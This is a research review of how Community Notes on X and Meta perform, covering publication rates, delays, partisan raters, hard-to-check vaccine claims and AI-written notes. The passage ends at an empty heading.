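Partisanship could still be useful if it motivates people to do tedious unpaid work. Martel and colleagues tested this in a survey of 2,380 Americans in late 2022. Participants scrolled through 80 headlines, flagged any they thought were false or misleading, and explained each flag in writing. Almost a third (30.7%) flagged nothing, even though they were paid to take part.

The researchers measured political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, extreme positions on issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half of the participants submitted 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, while the less motivated half submitted 5,305, with 61.5% on false headlines. The more motivated participants targeted the other side more, but they were also better at picking out falsehoods.

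Martel and colleagues found similar patterns when they analysed dislike of the other party and extreme positions separately. This suggests that political knowledge, which should help people spot false news, does not explain the result. The instructions also encouraged accuracy by asking people to help social media companies identify misinformation.

Martel and colleagues analysed Birdwatch's first five months to see what volunteers did on a real site. Twitter had admitted 4,025 users, 74% of whom never wrote a note. They estimated each user's politics from the accounts that user followed, and hired two fact-checkers to assess 461 of the tweets that users had called misleading.

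| Users | Flags on these tweets | Flags on misleading tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Less politically extreme half | 397 | 79.1% |
| More politically extreme half | 801 | 78.9% |

The more extreme users wrote twice as many flags as the less extreme users and were right just as often. Without these users, Birdwatch would have lost about two-thirds of the correct flags on these tweets. About five-sixths of all the flags were on posts from the other political side, but most of those posts were misleading. This fits headline experiments, where politics affects people's thresholds for judging a headline true more than their ability to tell true from false.

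The study cannot show that partisanship caused people to contribute more, because Martel and colleagues did not change anyone's motivation. They also chose to include more tweets with several notes, and those tweets may have been easier to judge. More importantly, the study examined which posts people flagged, but whether a note is published depends on how people rate it. A Democrat who correctly flags false Republican posts helps the system, but if they also vote down every correction of a Democratic post, those corrections are less likely to appear.

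### How few notes appear, and how late

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, or 10.0%. Andreou and Sirivianos found a rate of 10.85% in their 2026 data, counting only notes with at least five ratings. Truong and colleagues cite 8.3% for all notes between January 2021 and January 2025.

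The rate varies greatly by topic. The table shows some of the groups that Andreou and Sirivianos made by keyword search, along with a measure of how much the notes divided raters politically (the average size of the note factor, ignoring its sign).

| Topic | Notes published | Political division |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
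| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

Note quality could explain part of the difference, since a fake giveaway is easier to expose than a misleading claim about immigration. The keywords also covered only about a fifth of all notes. Still, the ranking is roughly what you would expect from a rule that requires agreement across political lines.

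Political division doesn't fully explain which notes X publishes. Raters were less divided between left and right on the Israel and Gaza notes than on the election notes, but X published fewer of the Israel and Gaza notes. Raters can also disagree along the second division that Andreou and Sirivianos identified, which they interpret as trust in institutions. They found that among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, X published 71.5% when raters also agreed along the second division and 11.7% when they were furthest apart.

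Other notes fail because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculated that the rate would have been 11.68% if Greek notes had received as many ratings as notes in general. More raters would help in small language communities, but they would do little for a note that already has hundreds of ratings from two sides that disagree.

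A published note can later disappear, because the algorithm keeps updating its score as new ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes lost their helpful status and disappeared, leaving only 7.0% of all proposed notes on display. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential or left-leaning users.

Some of these losses are to be expected even without any partisan reaction, because a note appears as soon as its score is high enough, and some notes get there through a lucky run of early ratings and drop back later. But Chuai and colleagues found that ratings became more polarised once a note was public. People who usually agreed with the note's writer gave it more support, while people who usually disagreed gave it more negative ratings. The researchers' calculations suggest that the second group's ratings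 were an important cause of the disappearances.

Notes also tend to arrive late. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note in the year to March 2025. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours over a longer period. An average can be much higher than a median if a few notes take days to appear.

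Suppose that without a note, people would repost a false story 1,000 times, 750 of them before a note could appear. If the note then halves the remaining 250 reposts, the total falls to 875. The note would therefore reduce total reposts by only 12.5%, even though it halves those made after it appears.

Delays can be longer in a crisis. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts containing false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% of the posts had a visible note, and the median delay for those notes was 46 hours. Half of the remaining posts had at least one proposed note that had not received enough helpful ratings.

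### Simulating the notes that should have appeared

Many proposed notes are poor, so a low publication rate does not by itself show that the algorithm works badly. Measuring its mistakes requires knowing which notes deserved to appear. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters. They gave each note a true level of helpfulness, generated ratings from it, and ran X's published code on those ratings. They calculated the suppression rate, the percentage of truly helpful notes that the algorithm failed to publish.

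Truong and colleagues ran a small test with no political polarisation, in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The suppression rate was 1.3%. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed as unevenly as they are on X. The suppression rate exceeded 40% under every condition they tried, and 80% when raters differed greatly in how lenient they were.

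The contrast between the two tests suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the problem, though the tests also differed in how much the notes varied in quality. When most raters see only a few notes, the algorithm has little evidence to tell whether a note was rated highly because it is good, because its raters are lenient, or because they share its viewpoint.

The algorithm also published some unhelpful notes. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful by the simulation's standard. Both kinds of error became more common when raters mostly chose notes from their own side, and less common when they mostly chose the other side's. The habit of seeking out opponents' content may therefore help the algorithm, if people rate it honestly. Truong and colleagues also found that a small minority of dishonest raters could keep many helpful notes from appearing.

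These percentages come from simulated raters who followed the same formula that the algorithm uses, so they are not estimates of how many good notes X suppresses. Real people may behave in ways the formula does not describe. The simulation also counted a note as helpful even if its true score was just above 0.40, so some of the errors must have involved borderline notes.

Evidence from real notes is more limited but points the same way. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 most-rated proposed notes about the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of those. All 11 had plenty of ratings, so a shortage of volunteers cannot explain why the other nine did not appear.

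### Election rumours in 2026

After a late update to the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, for example, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 new votes. The Associated Press's automatic feed had updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

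The claim was easy to check against the county's public records. Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles and a Trump appointee, reviewed those records and said it was false. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* counted 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly explained that the claim was false, and eight argued that it was true. Even so, none of the 60 had reached helpful status by 10 June.

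NoteTracker, a tool from Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes with too few ratings from those on which raters are deadlocked. It put nearly all of these notes in the deadlocked group. As with Note A in the worked example, it seems that more ratings in the same proportions from each side would not have raised their intercepts.

The article's explanation, party-line disagreement, is plausible, but its data came from the notes and their status history rather than individual ratings. The data therefore show that raters disagreed, but not how each side voted or why. The formula does not distinguish motivated objections from sincere ones.

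The system had a broader test before the midterm elections on 3 November. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of *The Atlantic*, who wrote that Community Notes "would seem to offer a bulwark against bogus claims of vote-rigging". NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, had already published a study of posts that made false claims about the midterms, such as a claim that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts had notes, and 93.1% had none. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

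These numbers imply a sample of about 188 posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that the percentage applies only to the posts NewsGuard sampled, not to every false claim about the election on X. The percentage also doesn't show how many of the posts had a good note that raters failed to approve and how many had no proposed note.

NewsGuard's 93.1% is not directly comparable with a well-known figure from the 2024 election. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had examined 283 misleading posts about the election and found that accurate notes were not visible on 209 of them, or 74%. According to Truong and colleagues, someone had already written an accurate note for each of these posts. The 74% therefore measures how often accurate notes failed to appear, while NewsGuard's figure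 also includes posts that nobody tried to correct, so the difference between the two does not show that the system got worse.

### Meta's version

Meta introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in 2025, replacing a programme that had paid professional fact-checkers. Meta started with X's published algorithm. In a description that appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*, Meta says the system looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, using only their rating histories. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reports that it publishes about 6% of proposed notes.

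In September 2026, Meta said that its American programme was adding notes to twice as many posts a day as professional fact-checkers had labelled. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked whether those notes reached the same kind of false claim. He looked at posts that the American bureau of AFP, a news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election.

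Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time to establish itself. That may explain part of the gap, but even on X, about four-fifths of the posts that AFP had debunked had no note. Meta's claim about volume could still be true, because volunteers may add many notes to posts that professionals would not have chosen, while leaving divisive or hard-to-check claims without notes.

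Meta's notes from the month before the midterms support this explanation. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) uses 6,519 published notes from 4 October to 3 November, collected from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as concerning US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

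Some of the political notes corrected politicians, whose false posts Meta had previously barred its professional fact-checkers from flagging. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts. Raters judge only whether a note is helpful, and they had found these notes helpful. Because Meta doesn't publish the notes that failed or their ratings, outside researchers cannot tell whether its volunteers never wrote corrections of the most serious false claims, or wrote them but failed to agree on them.

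## Vaccine posts on Community Notes: do raters avoid claims that are hard to check?

Wack and colleagues found that, among 2,250 vaccine posts on X from January 2024 to June 2025, those that were harder to fact-check were less likely to get a public note. They attribute this to raters avoiding mental effort. The pattern has reasonable support, but their explanation has less, because the same pattern could arise if raters were being careful, if notes on hard claims were less complete, or if X showed those notes to fewer people.

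### How the researchers measured difficulty

Wack and colleagues began with posts that contained words such as "vaxx" or "jab" and had at least one proposed note calling them misleading. They kept those still online on 23 August 2025 and recruited 382 American adults through Prolific, a survey platform, to judge them. Each participant saw 15 posts as screenshots, without any notes, and the researchers randomly assigned two participants to each post. (A fault in the survey forced them to discard everyone's fifteenth post.)

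Participants first said whether a post made a claim about vaccine safety. If they saw one, they rated from 1 to 5 how believable it was, how believable others would find it, and how difficult it would be to fact-check. Dropping the posts in which neither participant saw such a claim left 2,250 of the original 2,865.

The researchers then used X's public data to check whether any note on each post had helpful status and how many ratings the post's most popular note had received. They used each note's final status, so any note that raters first approved and later rejected counted as a failure, even if it had appeared on the post for a time.

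### Fewer public notes and fewer ratings

Notes appeared on 9.3% of the posts that participants judged very easy to check and 5.0% of those they judged very difficult, and the rate fell with each step up in difficulty. These percentages count each participant's judgment separately. Only about 200 of the 3,512 judgments were "very difficult", so the 5.0% represents about ten judgments.

The odds ratio is more reliable because it uses all the answers. Each extra point of difficulty multiplied the odds of a public note by 0.81 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.91), after adjusting for likes, reposts and the author's followers. For a post with a 9.3% chance of a note, one more point would lower the chance to about 7.7%.

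Posts with hard-to-check claims seem less likely to get a public note, rather than just slower to get one. Only 155 of the 2,250 posts had a public note, and 139 of those notes appeared within a day. Among the 155, difficulty was not significantly related to how quickly the note appeared, though the sample could be too small to detect a moderate delay.

Volunteers wrote about as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, with an average of 1.15 per post. But Wack and colleagues included only posts with at least one note, so any hard claim that volunteers looked at and left without a note is missing from the data. The result shows that a hard claim with one note was about as likely as an easy one to get a second, but it does not show that writers are less put off by effort than raters are.

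The difference was in the ratings. The table shows the average number of ratings for the most popular note on each post and how that number changed with each extra point of difficulty. The number in italics was not statistically significant.

| Ratings | Average per note | Change per point | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1 | −6.5 | −9% |
| Helpful | 37.0 | −5.1 | −14% |
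| Not helpful | 30.4 | *−1.3* | −4% |

From the easiest claims to the hardest, the total falls by about 26 ratings.

### Believable claims are harder to check

Participants found hard-to-check claims more believable, so any tendency to leave such claims uncorrected matters more. On average, they gave the claims they considered hardest to check a believability score of 2.80 out of 5, compared with 1.70 for the easiest.

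Part of this link arose because some participants gave high scores to everything. When Wack and colleagues compared only the answers that the same person gave to different posts, each extra point of difficulty was associated with 0.11 more points of believability, down from 0.32. The link was still clearly significant.

The researchers also averaged the two participants' answers for each post. Public notes appeared on 10.5% of the posts that were easy to check, but on only 4.6% (about 23) of the 496 posts that were both hard to check and believable (95% interval roughly 3% to 7%). At the rate for easy-to-check posts, about 52 of the 496 would have had notes.

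Wack and colleagues then asked whether believable claims fail to get notes because they are hard to check. Before they added difficulty to the model, each extra point of believability multiplied the odds of a public note by 0.90 (interval 0.80 to 1.01, p = .063). With difficulty included, the odds ratio for believability moved closer to 1, at 0.94, and difficulty had a significant odds ratio of 0.82. They calculate that difficulty accounts for about 48% of the effect of believability.

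That percentage is uncertain because it is a share of a total effect that might be zero. On the log scale, the total effect is ln(0.90) = −0.105 and the part that runs through difficulty is −0.050, which gives 48%. If the true total were half as large, the same −0.050 would be nearly all of it. An appendix also gives the odds ratio for believability as 1.05 rather than 0.94, in what appears to be the same model. Difficulty is significant in both versions, so the finding about difficulty does not depend on this calculation.

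### Staying away or disagreeing

A note can fail because few people rate it or because its raters disagree. Wack and colleagues counted ratings to tell which happened with claims that are hard to check. More disagreement should bring more "not helpful" ratings, while avoidance should lower the total. Notes on these claims received fewer ratings in total and no more "not helpful" ratings, so the researchers conclude that raters disengaged.

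However, disengagement alone does not explain the counts. If people skipped hard claims regardless of what they thought of the note, helpful and unhelpful ratings should both have fallen by about 9%. Instead, helpful ratings fell by about 14% and unhelpful ones by about 4%. A second model, better suited to counts, estimates falls of 9% and 4%. The percentage of ratings that were helpful also dropped by 0.8 percentage points for each point of difficulty, though this was not quite significant (p = .065). People who might have approved of the note seem to have been more likely to skip rating it, or some who did rate it approved less.

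Counting ratings also misses disagreement between sides, which is the kind that matters most to the bridging algorithm. The algorithm looks for agreement between sides, as with Note A in the previous section, so a drop in helpful ratings from only one side could keep a note from being shown without changing the overall percentage much. Wack and colleagues did not split the ratings by the raters' viewpoints, so their results can't rule this out.

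The analysis may understate disengagement because it covers only the 1,538 posts with at least one rated note. It excludes posts whose notes nobody rated, and those would be the clearest sign that people stayed away.

It is also unclear how much a shortage of ratings would hurt these notes. Even notes on the hardest claims averaged more than 50 ratings, far above the minimum of five. But a few notes with very many ratings can raise the average well above what is typical. In *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of posts that users had asked to have verified, notes that flagged a post as misleading had a mean of 186 ratings but a median of 56. A typical vaccine note probably had far fewer than 69 ratings, and a few more might have changed the outcome for some notes.

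### How small savings of effort add up

Wack and colleagues extend the lack-of-reasoning account from individual readers to groups of volunteers. When volunteers each save a little effort, a whole class of claims can go uncorrected.

Suppose 60 raters see each of two notes. The first corrects an absurd claim, and 15 raters rate it. The second corrects a plausible claim about a clinical trial. Judging it would mean spending ten minutes reading the trial, so only three rate it. The raters who skipped it did nothing wrong, but three ratings are too few for the algorithm to give the note a status, so the plausible claim stays uncorrected.

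Averaging can remove much of the error in a paid panel's hurried answers, but it cannot supply ratings that nobody gave.

The incentives on X make skipping more attractive. *Patterns in Fact-Checking for Community Notes on Xitter*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk by Wack, gives one explanation, which is that harder tasks take more effort but bring no greater reward. Each rater can also expect someone else to do the work, since one experienced rater is about as useful to the algorithm as another. Meta's system could have the same weakness, because under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors choose which proposed notes to rate from a feed.

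### What the difficulty ratings measured

All of this assumes that the survey measured how hard claims are to check, but the two people who judged each post hardly agreed. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.075, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Differences between posts accounted for only about 7.5% of the variation in difficulty ratings, and the rest came from differences between participants and from chance. Averaging the two ratings raises the reliability only to about 0.14.

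Wack and colleagues reply that random measurement error usually hides a relationship rather than creating one, so the true effect is probably larger than their estimate. Their other results fit this. When they averaged the two ratings to reduce noise, the effect grew, with the odds ratio moving from 0.81 to 0.75. It also grew when they adjusted for each participant's rating habits. Because they had assigned posts at random, those habits could have produced the result only by chance.

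This answers the worry about noise well, but it doesn't show what the remaining 7.5% consists of. The sarcastic example post in their appendix begins "Get the vaccine they said" and then repeats "safe & effective". Participants were instructed to count insinuations of harm as claims. Such a post is hard to fact-check because it hardly asserts anything, and a rater might reasonably think it needs no note. In *Fact-check?*, "note not needed" was the reason for 54.3% of the unhelpful ratings on notes that flagged a post.

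To find out what made claims seem difficult, the researchers tested 15 features of the wording, such as capital letters, statistics and the names of organisations. Together, the features explained 1.1% of the variation in difficulty ratings, and only the length of the post was a significant predictor. Wack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants judged substance rather than style. This is weak evidence, because participants agreed so little that no feature of the posts could have explained much of the variation.

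An automated check provides better support. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 search the web and judge each post, with GPT-5 handling the doubtful cases. The hardest third of posts took 77 seconds on average and the easiest third 66. About half of that difference is because hard posts contain more claims (2.30 compared with 2.12), but the model also took slightly longer per claim and was a little less confident about hard posts.

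Even an accurate measure of difficulty would differ from the effort a rater faces, because survey participants imagined checking a claim from scratch, while raters on X see a note in which someone has already found and linked to evidence. Raters also volunteered for the work and may know more about vaccines than people on Prolific.

### Notes that X shows to more raters

A low rating count might also mean that few raters saw the note. X helps contributors find notes to rate. According to *Needs Your Help ranking*, a September 2024 page of X's contributor guide, contributors have a tab with up to ten posts whose notes need ratings. They also get alerts about some notes and see previews of others in their feeds.

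X chooses these notes partly by how well they have done so far. The criteria include a writer with a good record and a current score that is not low. The guide's examples of what helps a note include being "highly rated by initial raters" and having a score close to the threshold for helpful status. X also favours recent posts that it expects to become popular.

The number of ratings a note gets therefore depends partly on how its first raters judge it. Suppose the first ten raters of a note on a hard-to-check claim like it slightly less than the first ten raters of a note on an easy one, perhaps because the rebuttal is incomplete. X is then less likely to promote the note on the hard claim, so fewer people see it. That note gets fewer ratings, and especially fewer "helpful" ones, even if everyone who saw it was willing to check the claim. This is close to the pattern Wack and colleagues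 found.

Publication can also add ratings, because contributors continue to rate notes after they appear. Notes appeared on 9.3% of the easiest claims and 5.0% of the hardest. If each public note collected 300 more ratings than it would have while hidden, that gap of 4.3 percentage points would by itself make the average number of ratings about 13 higher for the easiest claims, which is half the actual difference of 26. The 300 is only a guess, but the example shows how extra ratings that result from publication could be mistaken for its cause.

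This is a problem for one of the researchers' further analyses, in which notes with more ratings were much more likely to be public. They interpret this to mean that notes on difficult claims get fewer ratings and therefore fail to become public. But promotion and publication would also produce a correlation between ratings and being public, and the link between difficulty and fewer ratings was not quite significant (p = .054).

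Wack and colleagues adjusted for each post's likes and reposts, so popularity alone is unlikely to explain the missing ratings. They could not adjust for how many raters saw each note. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which describes a dataset of notes, X's public files cover notes, ratings, membership and requests for notes. The files do not record who saw a note but did not rate it. Counting only the ratings from a note's first hour would reduce the problem, since X would have had less time to promote successful notes.

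### Weaker notes, true claims and sensible caution

Some notes deserve to fail, and notes on hard claims had slightly fewer links to sources, averaging 3.5 compared with 4.0 for notes on easy claims. Raters were also slightly more likely to mark notes on hard claims as missing key points, though no more likely to call them incorrect, biased or badly sourced.

Wack and colleagues reply that these differences are small next to the loss of about 25 ratings. Comparing links with ratings is not very informative, because one missing study can matter more than three links to news reports. They argue more convincingly that poor notes and missing raters may have the same cause, since a volunteer will also struggle to write a complete rebuttal of a claim that takes a long time to check. If so, difficulty still lowers the chance of a correction, but note writers are responsible as well as raters.

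The automated check is evidence against another possible explanation, that hard claims are more often true and raters are right to withhold approval from notes that call them misleading. GPT judged 18.0% of the easy posts, 14.9% of the medium ones and 21.0% of the hard ones to be true, with no significant trend. Even if no true post ever received a public note, the three-point difference between easy and hard posts would lower the rate of public notes on hard posts by only about 4%, whereas the actual rate roughly halved.

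In the same check, GPT judged 72.4% of the posts false, 16.9% true and 7.2% uncertain, and found no factual claim in the rest, so the sample was not all misinformation. GPT could also make the same mistakes as the raters on a plausible claim. Repeating the main analysis with only the posts that GPT judged false would be a more direct test.

A rater who skips a claim they cannot assess may be conscientious rather than lazy. Someone who has read the note and its sources and still isn't sure does more good by not rating it than by guessing. The journalist in Resnick and colleagues' study who often declined to judge an article for lack of information was not necessarily being lazy.

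X's rules also give raters a reason to be cautious. New members earn the right to write notes through a score called Rating Impact, which Twitter introduced in 2022. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that a rating that conflicts with a note's eventual status lowers this score, so new members who want to write notes do best to rate only notes whose status is easy to predict. X scores raters and gives more weight to those who are good at identifying helpful notes, contrary to a footnote in which Wack and colleagues state that no mechanism exists for rating the ratings.

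Effort, uncertainty and fear of losing points could each lead a rater to skip the same note. Telling these reasons apart would take an experiment, such as one that gives some raters a summary of the evidence. If those raters then rated more of the hard notes, the effort of checking would be the likely obstacle. If they didn't, real uncertainty or the scoring rules would be the more likely cause.

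### Which falsehoods people want removed

Raters might also neglect plausible falsehoods because they think absurd ones are more urgent. Jalbert and Wack studied this in *Misaligned Moderation?*, a 2026 working paper on conspiracy beliefs. According to Wack and colleagues' summary, members of the public preferred to remove implausible false content, but only removing plausible content reduced conspiracy beliefs.

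If raters on X have the same intuition, they would spend their time on the least damaging falsehoods, even if they were willing to work hard. This explanation is an alternative to laziness, since it concerns what people think is worth correcting. But the participants were deciding what to remove, a more drastic step than attaching a note. Someone who values free speech might want to delete only what is obviously false and still be glad to see a plausible claim corrected.

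People do think about consequences when they make such decisions. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) found that people were more willing to remove a post when its consequences were more severe and when the account had posted misinformation before. Participants also acted against anti-vaccination posts more often than against climate change denial. Perhaps people notice how harmful a claim would be if someone believed it, but think less about how many people will believe it.

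### Evidence from other topics

Wack and colleagues regard vaccines as a hard test for their theory. They argue that raters should be willing to make an effort on such an important and emotive subject, so if raters avoid claims that are hard to check even here, they probably do so more often on duller subjects. That is possible, but vaccine notes also tend to rely on health agencies, and raters seem divided over whether to trust institutions, so disagreement may matter more on this topic than on most. The results could look different for financial fraud or foreign policy.

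Research on elections suggests that notes go unpublished when raters disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed notes about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They found that X's system published too few of these notes compared with others, and attributed this to a rule that works against any note that divides raters. The false claim about the Los Angeles vote count also went uncorrected, although it was easy to check.

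De la Fuente and colleagues found that about half of the notes displayed on roughly 27,000 posts concerned soft news, such as culture and lifestyle. Raters may find soft news easier to check, but they also have less reason to disagree about it. To separate these two explanations, a study would need posts that are hard to check but not political, such as a misleading claim about a pension product, and political posts that anyone can check in a minute.

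## AI-written notes and other ways to save raters' effort

Before a note appears on X, someone has to notice a post that needs one, someone has to write the note, and other people have to rate it. Most recent changes to Community Notes make it easier to choose posts or write notes. But raters' time is scarcer, so extra notes can mean more notes waiting for ratings. AI writers have raised the number of published notes partly by choosing posts where raters are likely to approve a note. This saves raters' effort, but it does little to encourage notes on the hard claims that volunteers seem to avoid.

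### Asking readers which posts need notes

Since July 2024, X users with a verified phone number have been able to request a note on a post. When enough people do so, X alerts its most successful note writers. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests, the threshold at the time.

Writers proposed notes on 53.6% of these posts, but they would have written many of those notes without a request. The researchers estimate that requests prompted notes on about 12% of posts. Their abstract describes this as a share of all requested posts, and their introduction as a share of those that received notes, so the figure is between 6.5% and 12% of requested posts. Raters found these notes more helpful and less divisive than others, partly because the writers had picked the more misleading posts. Writers were less likely to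 respond to requests about political posts.

Requests for notes save volunteers the work of finding posts, but they do not seem to have led human writers to write many more notes. They may matter more to AI writers, which can only write about posts in feeds that X builds from users' doubts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe these feeds from inside the company in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A post can enter the largest feed after a single signal, such as a user asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. The smallest feed requires several formal requests, and half its posts were more than ten hours old when they entered it.

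### Seven months of AI notes

X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. Between then and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of published ones, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* by R Street, an American think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation. The table compares AI and human notes, with ratings per note calculated from R Street's totals.

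| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings per proposed note | 55 | 81 |
| Ratings per published note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

AI notes needed a third as many ratings per published note because X published them twice as often and each one attracted about two-thirds as many ratings. Only the higher publication rate is clearly a gain in efficiency, since a note can get few ratings simply because few people see it.

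The publication rates are not quite comparable either. In 17.6% of human notes, the writer classed the post as not misleading, an option AI writers don't have. If X published none of those notes, its publication rate for the other human notes would be 10.9%. That is the highest the rate could be, and it is still well below the rate for AI notes.

The near-equal times to a verdict are measured from when the writer submitted the note, so they don't include the time a false post had already been circulating. They also exclude notes that never reached a verdict.

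R Street argues that many more AI notes would succeed if enough people rated them. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street applied each AI writer's success rate to 7,040 notes with too few ratings, and predicts that 6,193 more notes would be published. This estimate is probably too high. X tends to promote notes that do well with their first raters, so the notes that reached a verdict were probably better than those that didn't.

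R Street therefore recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with good records, and says that X currently ignores those records in its queue. But according to Miller and colleagues, X already prioritizes notes by top writers in the notifications it sends to raters.

AI-written notes can create work for raters as well as save it. Raters' most common complaint about these notes was that the post did not need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly gave the origin of a character in a meme but did not reflect that the post was a joke. Assuming 90 seconds per rating, R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes that they marked as unnecessary.

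### Do AI writers choose easier posts?

R Street found that AI notes did better than human notes on every main topic, including politics and war. But each topic contains both easy and hard claims, so the AI notes may still have been on easier posts. Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts is more informative.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. X published 13.1% of these notes and 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts, but this comparison is unfair in both directions. Only 814 of the posts had both kinds of note, and where they did, about two-thirds of the human notes came first and so had more time to collect ratings.

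To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note got the higher rating 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

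Easier posts therefore probably don't explain all of the AI writers' success. But such a small advantage would probably not double the publication rate, so the choice of posts may explain much of R Street's gap. Li and Bakker tested only one AI writer, and others could be better or worse.

The advantage also depended on the rater's politics, and was largest near the centre and smaller toward both ends. The coefficients in Li and Bakker's main model imply that it disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. AI notes may therefore help least where the two sides are already deadlocked.

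X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, openly selects which posts to write notes for. Before it drafts a note, a model predicts whether the post will get a published note. In June 2026, this model discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Other models then reject drafts that they predict raters will dislike. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings.

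This saves raters' time. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones that month, while using 22% of all ratings. The model also drops posts that few people will see, so a discarded post is not necessarily a hard one. But the system would also tend to drop a divisive claim on which notes rarely succeed, however false it is.

X's limits on AI writers reward the same behaviour. The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is its published notes minus those rated not helpful, as a share of its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Suppose that none of a writer's notes are rated not helpful, and that 20% of its notes on easy claims are published, compared with 10% on hard ones. The writer could then get about 100 notes a day published by sticking to easy claims,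 but only about five by sticking to hard ones.

There is strong evidence that AI writers choose posts likely to succeed, but only indirect evidence that they avoid hard claims, because none of these studies measured how hard the chosen posts were to check. Wack and colleagues tried to measure this for vaccine posts.

### A bot for the midterms

Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI writer to correct false claims about the 2026 midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), published that October, describes how the bot looks for note requests about American elections, searches for evidence and drafts a correction. Several models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submission.

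Finding evidence proved harder than writing notes. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. An election official might explain an incident on Facebook, which the bot cannot read, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts elsewhere. New rumours are even harder to check, because the people with direct knowledge have to find out what happened, and on election day they are busy running the election.

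An accurate, neutral note could also fail with raters, because the bot saves people the work of drafting but cannot make the two sides agree. DiResta points out that AI writers as well as humans wrote the unsuccessful notes about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles.

DiResta also reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. In May 2026, Indicator had found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes over three weeks, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues' paper supports DiResta's claim, since they write that the Community Writer uses several accounts and produces about half of all published notes.

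The Community Writer must follow the same rules as outside AI writers, and volunteers rate its notes. Even so, one company's software now strongly influences which posts receive corrections. If it consistently misses a kind of falsehood, the effect will be much larger than if one volunteer does.

### Helping people to write

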